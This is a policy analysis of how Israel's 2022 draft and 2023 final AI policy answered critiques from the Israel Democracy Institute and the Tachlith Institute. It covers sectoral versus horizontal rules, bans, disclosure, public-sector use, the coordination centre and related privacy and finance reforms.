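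1. When developers collect data, regulators should ask why they want it, which uses are permitted, and whether a single body should hold it at all.
2. When developers train the model, regulators should examine the risks that arise from the learning process.
3. When a company builds the model into a customer's product, regulators should check that it meets Israeli contract and consumer protection requirements.

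The drafters had described a similar sequence, taken from OECD experts, that runs from data collection and model building through testing and a pilot to continuous monitoring in use. The institute wanted separate regulatory requirements for each stage.

A harder question arises when developers collect the data abroad by means Israel would not allow. The opinion's example is a system trained on data from Chinese social-credit programmes, which track how citizens live to rate them. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues compared this to using intelligence that a foreign state had obtained by torture in an Israeli criminal trial. They thought Israel needed an answer but did not propose one.

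The comparison explains the moral objection that a country can benefit from a practice it condemns, but it is less helpful for designing a rule. A judge can exclude one piece of evidence, but a trained model combines a vast number of records, and a buyer may not know where they came from. A strict ban could also keep many foreign systems out of Israel, which the drafters feared would happen with any uniquely Israeli requirement. A duty to disclose the main sources of training data would be easier to enforce, especially if government tenders required it first.

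In *Human, Machine, State*, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler proposed assessing a system's risk by first judging how dangerous it could be as designed. The assessment would then consider how closely the system's task matches its outcome, and so whether it could cause harm outside its intended role. They thought a system's purpose should also influence the choice of model, including whether developers may use a more opaque one.

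The American hospital programme shows why the second step matters. It was meant to find the patients who most needed care, but it used past spending as a sign of medical need. An assessor who looked only at the intended use could have missed this mismatch. The second step is also harder to do in advance, because a mismatch may appear only after the system has been used on real people. It therefore works best with the continued monitoring that both the drafters and the institute supported.

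### Combining horizontal and sectoral rules

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues recommended combining horizontal and sectoral rules. They saw different advantages in each, but listed problems only for a purely sectoral system.

| | Horizontal rules | Sectoral rules |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Cover every business and use; allow a common duty of disclosure, a register and red lines; make enforcement more effective and increase public trust | Fit the problems of each field; draw on the knowledge of people who work there; give clear answers to specific questions |
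| Gaps | The opinion names none directly, but its case for sectoral rules implies that general ones may be too imprecise | May contradict one another; leave some uses without a regulator; preserve differences in technical knowledge between authorities |

One of the critique's sectoral examples was a rule that New York City had recently added to its administrative code. It requires independent bias audits of any software used to decide or recommend whom to hire or promote. Such an audit can examine selection rates for actual jobs, a check that a general duty to avoid discrimination does not specify. It can also reveal patterns that a rejected applicant cannot see from a single decision.

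New York City's rule covers only employment, so it doesn't apply to a landlord who uses similar software to choose tenants. Illinois has a different law, which requires employers to notify applicants when they use AI to analyze video interviews. Applicants' protection can therefore depend on where the job is and how the employer assesses them. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues used the New York rule to show what a sectoral rule can look like. It was too new in 2022 to show whether employers would comply, so it is not evidence that such rules work.

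A horizontal law could require testing wherever AI affects important decisions, and the employment regulator could then define what a fair test of hiring software involves. The opinion does not go into this detail or settle whether the law or the regulator's rules would prevail in a conflict. Without a provision for such conflicts, a company might have to assess the same system twice.

The Tachlith Institute agreed with much of the diagnosis but rejected a broad, economy-wide law because of its cost to industry. Instead, it proposed a "regulator of regulators" that could issue binding guidance to sectoral authorities and reconsider their decisions on regulatory policy. It took the model from a 2018 draft law on cyber defence. It thought the drafters' coordination centre, which had no such powers, would have little influence, particularly over general-purpose systems that don't belong to a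 single sector.

A national regulator could resolve contradictions between sectors faster than parliament. But it would also need a statute to give it binding powers, and its instructions could not close gaps where sectoral authorities themselves lack the power to act. The Tachlith Institute preferred soft tools except where AI has an immediate and significant effect on human rights, or where waiting would make later regulation difficult. It cited social media companies, which developed automated content filtering with little regulation and became powerful before governments tried to control them. With that exception, its position comes fairly close to the IDI opinion.

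### A test in the health sector

The institute had a chance to examine sectoral rule-making in practice when the Health Ministry asked for comments on guiding principles for developing medical technologies based on machine learning. Perl, Shwartz Altshuler and Gilboa (2023) replied in a letter dated 19 January. Daniella Gilboa was a co-founder and chief executive of AIVF, a fertility-technology company, so she had a commercial interest in how Israel regulated medical AI.

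The institute first criticized the ministry for translating a 2021 document by the American, Canadian and British medical regulators word for word, without adapting it to Israel. By contrast, it praised the Innovation Ministry's draft for its thorough preparation and said the guidelines from Singapore's health ministry were more precise. It recommended a committee of experts from several sectors.

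Copying foreign principles can sometimes be reasonable. The Innovation Ministry's draft had advised regulators to match leading countries, and Perl and colleagues acknowledged that American and European authorities do most of the licensing of medical products. The institute itself wanted Israel to adopt Europe's AI prohibitions. Its objection to copying is stronger where local conditions matter, as they do for patient records. The letter describes the secondary use of these records, for research and development after a patient's treatment, as a legal grey area that Israeli law does not explicitly authorise. Perl and colleagues wanted the ministry to deal with consent, storage, further use and trade in the data before it set a policy for products that depend on them.

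Several of their other requests needed medical expertise:

- Hospitals should validate every system clinically, by a uniform method, before using it on patients, and developers should report updates that change the algorithm.
- The ministry should decide whether a new AI product must perform better than an existing one to get a licence. A slightly inferior system might still be useful where no specialist is available.
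- Doctors should have guidance on what to tell patients about an AI recommendation, and on what to do when they disagree with it.

Licensing is the institute's most concrete example of certainty helping innovation. A company cannot easily judge whether to develop a product if it does not know what standard the product must meet, whereas makers of conventional products know what regulators expect. Perl and colleagues also thought that clear data standards would help start-ups without large databases compete. Gilboa's position gave her both direct knowledge of such problems and a reason to emphasise them. In this case, companies lacked a clear test, which a health regulator could provide without a general AI law.

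The letter also raises problems that extend beyond medicine, including bias, transparency and the auditing of AI systems. It suggests borrowing rules already written elsewhere, such as those on liability for driverless cars. A horizontal law could set common requirements for these matters and leave clinical validation to the Health Ministry. The ministry's translated principles are only one case, but they show that a regulator with the relevant expertise will not necessarily use it.

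## What the government adopted and what it left out

The final policy appeared a year after the institute's opinion. By then Ofir Akunis had replaced Orit Farkash-Hacohen as innovation minister, and according to the IAPP he endorsed the policy on 13 December 2023. He kept the draft's main choices: sectoral regulation, a preference for soft tools, and non-binding ethical principles. *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), a client note from the Israeli law firm AYR, described the result as the draft's principles with "concrete and important additions".

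The policy began with less authority than a cabinet decision would have given it. In the ministry's announcement, which the science news site Hayadan carried as *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Akunis said he had adopted the conclusions himself. He intended to bring the cabinet a decision instructing regulators to follow them. The cabinet had not yet approved such a decision when *Israel's New AI Policy*, a primer from the Israel Tech Policy Institute, appeared some time after 22 December 2023.

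*Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the English summary from Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, sets out the recommendations. The table compares them with the draft and with what the institute had asked for.

| Issue | 2022 draft | IDI opinion | 2023 policy | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | No general AI law "at this stage" | Start preparing a law with enforceable rights | No general law, but a periodic review of the need for one | Israeli law still had no single definition of AI in August 2024 |
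| Bans | Names no forbidden use | Adopt at least the prohibitions in the EU proposal | English summary names no forbidden use | Israel signed a treaty in 2024 that requires its parties to consider bans |
| Public bodies | Outside the policy; legal guidance for ministries | Cover them in the same policy | Outside the policy; a separate one in preparation | The government invited bids for AI projects in ministries, with ethical risk among the criteria |
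| Leading ministry | Innovation, with help from Justice | Justice | Innovation chairs the steering committee; Justice has a seat | The coordination centre was barely staffed in its first months |
| Fit with other law | Existing law applies; regulators meet in a forum | Revise four areas of law to a timetable | Existing law applies; legislators may need to step in | The Knesset amended the privacy law in 2024 |
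| Horizontal rules | Voluntary principles for everyone | Binding horizontal rules combined with sectoral ones | Voluntary principles for everyone, with more coordination | Financial regulators issued a joint final report in December 2025 |

### A law under review

The draft policy left open the possibility of a later law. In the 2023 policy, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology called for officials to periodically assess the need for horizontal legislation, including for problems that arise in several sectors at once. According to the announcement in Hayadan, a steering committee will also examine from time to time whether the policy needs to change.

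This is the closest the government came to the institute's main demand, but reviewing whether a law is needed is different from preparing one. The summary sets no date for the first review, gives no test for when a law would become necessary, and assigns nobody to draft one. A committee could complete every review on schedule and conclude each time that no law is needed.

The reviewers may at least have better evidence than the drafters had, because the policy directs regulators to take immediate steps to map how the companies they supervise use AI and what risks follow. If the banking, insurance and employment authorities all found that people weren't finding out when a system had helped decide their case, that would be a good argument for a common duty of disclosure. However, the summary doesn't call for regulators to publish their maps, so outsiders might be unable to check the committee's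 conclusion.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute saw advantages in a flexible framework while the technology was changing fast, but thought it should not be a long-term approach. It recommended that Israel closely follow other leading economies' laws and pursue its own legislation. It attributed the government's caution partly to the difficulty Israel has in passing innovative laws quickly, and pointed out that privacy law reforms had been advancing piecemeal since 2011. That history could justify soft tools in the short term, but it also supports the IDI's argument for drafting early, because a statute that takes a decade to pass has to be started before the need is urgent.

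Ministers also had an economic reason to be careful. High-tech accounts for 18 per cent of Israel's GDP, nearly twice its share in the United States, according to Israel Innovation Authority figures cited by the IAPP. A bad rule could therefore cost Israel more than it would cost most countries, though not every AI rule would necessarily harm the industry. Israel still had no single definition of artificial intelligence in August 2024, according to *Israel*, a guide for lawyers (Zaltsman, Lestrel and Itzhaki, 2024).

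### What people are entitled to know

The institute wanted a law mainly for the sake of people about whom AI helps make decisions, and the final policy's wording on this point is more specific than the draft's. In 2022 the minister proposed only that developers and users take into account the need to inform people and explain decisions. Under the 2023 principle, people should know if they are interacting with an AI system or if one is helping to make a decision about them, and they should receive an explanation they can understand.

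Each part applies only "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases". The ministry also listed intellectual property among the factors to weigh, so a company could cite its trade secrets to justify explaining less. The policy does not specify when a person should oversee an AI system, and it says that requiring oversight is not always possible or even desirable because much of the value of AI comes from automation. This falls short of the human approval or appeal that Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues had asked for.

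The relevant wording is clearer than before, but the principles remain non-binding, so a rejected loan applicant still can't sue a lender for ignoring them.

### Forbidden uses

The English summary does not mention red lines. Because it concentrates on the chapter of recommendations, the longer Hebrew original might discuss them in its survey of foreign law, but a ban would normally appear among the recommendations. A ban also fits poorly with the summary's approach to risk, in which regulators weigh the risk of each use against its potential benefits and any measures that reduce the risk. A regulator could still forbid a particular use in its own sector, but the institute wanted the law to rule out some uses in advance.

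Two of the bans the institute considered most important, on social scoring by public authorities and on real-time biometric identification by police, would not have belonged in the policy anyway, because it deals with the private sector.

A treaty has since raised the question again. When the draft policy came out, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting a convention on AI. The Tachlith Institute had mentioned it in its own submission as an effort centred on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Israel took part in the committee that negotiated the convention and signed it in September 2024. Among other duties, parties must assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on AI uses that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

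This is weaker than the institute's recommendation, because a state can make the assessment and then ban nothing. The duties also bind only states that ratify the convention. The convention does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, the exemption that Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues feared a government would interpret too broadly. Still, it primarily covers public authorities, and it calls for a reasoned decision on whether to ban anything, a question that neither the 2022 draft nor the English summary addresses.

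### Government systems

The ministry again limited its policy to private companies, but this time it said more about the public sector. The 2023 summary states that parts of the policy can apply directly to government and that officials are developing a separate policy for it. The Israel Tech Policy Institute, like the IDI team, criticised the exclusion of the public sector, and reported that a separate committee was working on recommendations for it.

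The government's next steps mostly encouraged the use of AI. Zaltsman and colleagues described plans to promote AI in the public sector through funding, technical help and guidance on managing risk. The OECD's catalogue of national AI initiatives lists the Israeli policy, *עקרונות, מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית 2023* ("Principles, Policy, Regulation and Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence 2023"), and its entry describes an open call for AI projects in government. The organisers choose projects for their feasibility, expected impact and planning, and for how well the applicants manage ethical risks.

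The institute had wanted the government to use the state's buying power, and making the grant conditional on ethics is a sensible way to do so. A ministry that wants the grant has a reason to think about bias before it builds anything. But the condition applies only to projects that apply for the grant, and it does nothing for a citizen who later receives a wrong decision.

The same catalogue lists BizData, a free round-the-clock service from the Economy Ministry that uses AI to advise business owners on planning, regulation and markets. An owner might ask it whether a new café needs a particular permit, get a wrong answer, and open without the permit. It would then matter whether the owner knew the advice came from a machine and whether the ministry is accountable for it. The 2023 principles cover both points for companies, but how far they apply to a ministry depends on the separate policy.

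The war that began in October 2023 greatly expanded the state's use of AI. In a November 2024 audit of national preparedness, the State Comptroller of Israel (2024) noted that, besides its operational uses, AI had helped to identify and locate hostages and the dead. Few people would want to forbid that, but the institute had warned that emergency tools can pass into civilian use. The audit's background chapter doesn't report such a transfer, but the civilian policy of 2023 has no rule to prevent one.

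### The ministries and the coordination centre

The cabinet had confirmed the Innovation Ministry's lead ten months before the final policy. In Resolution 173, passed on 24 February 2023, it told the ministry to set up the knowledge and coordination centre that the draft had proposed. Two months earlier, the institute had asked the government to give the Justice Ministry the lead instead.

The final policy softened this somewhat by adding a steering committee. The Israel Tech Policy Institute lists eight members:

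- the director general of the Innovation Ministry, who chairs it
- the director of the centre
- the deputy attorney general for economic law, from the Justice Ministry
- the budget commissioner at the Finance Ministry
- the heads of the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority and the National Digital Agency
- the chief executive of the Innovation Authority, which supports the high-tech industry

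The privacy regulator can therefore object before the committee settles its advice. But it is one of eight members, and the committee only recommends a national strategy to the innovation minister, who decides. The institute's worry about a ministry that both promotes and restrains AI still applies, although more people with legal duties now take part.

The summary also describes the centre's work differently. It omits the task of encouraging AI across the economy, which the Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology had given the centre in the draft, and instead lists monitoring how the policy is carried out and reducing overlaps between regulators. The centre still only advises and coordinates. The ministry did not adopt the Tachlith Institute's proposal for a national regulator with binding powers.

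Whether the centre's advice is enough depends on who gives it. In a sectoral system, the centre is the main safeguard against the contradictions and gaps that the Israel Democracy Institute predicted. The ministry wrote that the centre should have a sufficient budget, but when the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its primer, the government had not allocated the money and recruitment had barely begun. A decision of 22 December 2023 allowed the government to appoint a senior official for AI without the usual civil service tender. The Israel Tech Policy Institute took this as a sign of the post's importance, but warned that the appointment could be political.

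The wider AI programme was also smaller than earlier plans. Resolution 173 authorised up to 500 million shekels for 2023 to 2026, including for research, infrastructure and the use of AI in government. Two expert reports from 2020 had recommended far more: one proposed 10 billion shekels over five years and the other 5.26 billion.

Work related to the policy continued. The OECD catalogue lists an expert forum to help the government develop a strategy for the safe use of AI, and a guide that explains regulatory sandboxes to Israeli regulators with examples from Israeli law. The national programme published a status report in April 2025. But none of this shows that the centre received the staff and budget it needed to keep dozens of regulators consistent.

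### Other laws and the financial sector

Like the draft, the 2023 policy starts from existing contract, tort, consumer and privacy law. It acknowledges that these laws may fail to cover a disruptive technology or may produce a socially undesirable result, and that legislators or regulators might then have to intervene. It sets no timetable for revising statutes, which Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues had requested. On intellectual property, it refers to a legal opinion about large AI models. Such an opinion can clarify existing law, but the institute wanted the Knesset to decide who owns a work made with AI.

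Privacy law has changed the most. The ministry had pointed out that developers want large stores of historical data to train their systems, while the law pushes organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. It also asked whether people should have a right to object to further processing of their data. In August 2024 the Knesset passed a broad amendment to the Protection of Privacy Law, which took effect a year later. The amendment gave the Privacy Protection Authority stronger powers to investigate and fine, and required many organisations to appoint a privacy officer.

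The amendment partly repairs what the institute had called a regulatory failure, since AI companies now face harsher consequences for misusing personal data. But it is a general privacy reform whose development began long before the dispute over AI, and it does not give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

Sectoral rules can become broader without a general law, as they have in finance. The Bank of Israel published the work of an interministerial team of the Justice and Finance ministries, the banking supervisor, the insurance and securities regulators and the competition authority. The team considered new problems, such as the difficulty of understanding how a system works, and familiar ones that AI could make worse, such as discrimination and manipulation. It issued its final report in December 2025. The OECD catalogue describes the finance initiative as flexible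 and sector-specific, with attention to bias, misuse of data and lack of transparency.

A joint approach reduces the risk that a bank and an insurer will face conflicting demands over the same software. It only partly addresses the institute's objection, because it does not cover a tenant or job applicant whom a similar system rejects. The idea predates the objection. The Tel Aviv researchers who advised the Justice Ministry in 2022 had recommended treating banking, securities and the capital market as one unit, and the drafters reported this in their annex.

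### Agreement and influence

The institute's opinion and the final policy overlap in several places, but the English summary gives no basis for crediting the institute. It mentions extensive consultations with government departments, the Innovation Authority, civil society, academia and companies, without linking any change to a particular submission.

The most noticeable new language in the 2023 policy describes innovation and ethics as "synergistic and mutually complementary", whereas the minister had spoken of a balance in the draft. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues had argued for a similar view, as had the Tachlith Institute. The institute also expected stricter rules to improve respect for human rights in small companies and start-ups, because many of them make no voluntary commitments. It is unclear whether either submission prompted the change.

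The change is also smaller than it looks. In the same summary, the ministry asks regulators to "strike a balance between the various rights and interests" and warns that broad duties to explain could inhibit innovation. It adopted the language of harmony but still weighed one aim against the other, which is probably unavoidable in any actual rule.

Other additions could just as plausibly have come from elsewhere. The clearer principle on disclosure resembles the institute's demand that people should know when they are talking to a chatbot, but the Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology had already said in its 2022 annex that developers and users should generally disclose this. The annex also called for frequent review of any rules on AI, so the periodic review of horizontal legislation need not have come from the institute either.

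In the final policy, the government promises future work on foundation models, another term for general-purpose models. The Tachlith Institute had warned that such systems would fall between sectoral regulators. By the end of 2023, however, ChatGPT had been out for a year, and officials probably didn't need a submission to notice the subject. The institute had also complained that the draft overlooked vulnerable groups such as minors, and the 2023 summary mentions vulnerable groups when it discusses disclosure. Here too, the order of events is consistent with the institute having influenced the policy but doesn't prove that it did.

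The 2023 policy includes none of the demands that set the IDI team apart. The team wanted the Justice Ministry to be in charge, Israeli law to include the European prohibitions, and the government to be drafting a statute already. The institute may have helped persuade officials on smaller points, especially since it had addressed its opinion to two people closely involved in the drafting, but no published account credits it with a change.

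The institute does not appear to have published a formal response to the final text. It turned instead to the public bodies that the policy had left out. On 1 December 2024, Shwartz Altshuler (2024) issued a questionnaire for public authorities, which the institute lists alongside a guide to adopting new technologies in government. Authorities can use the questionnaire before buying a system, without waiting for the Knesset or the separate government policy. Using it is voluntary, as following the ethical principles is for companies, unless a ministry makes the answers a condition of its tenders.
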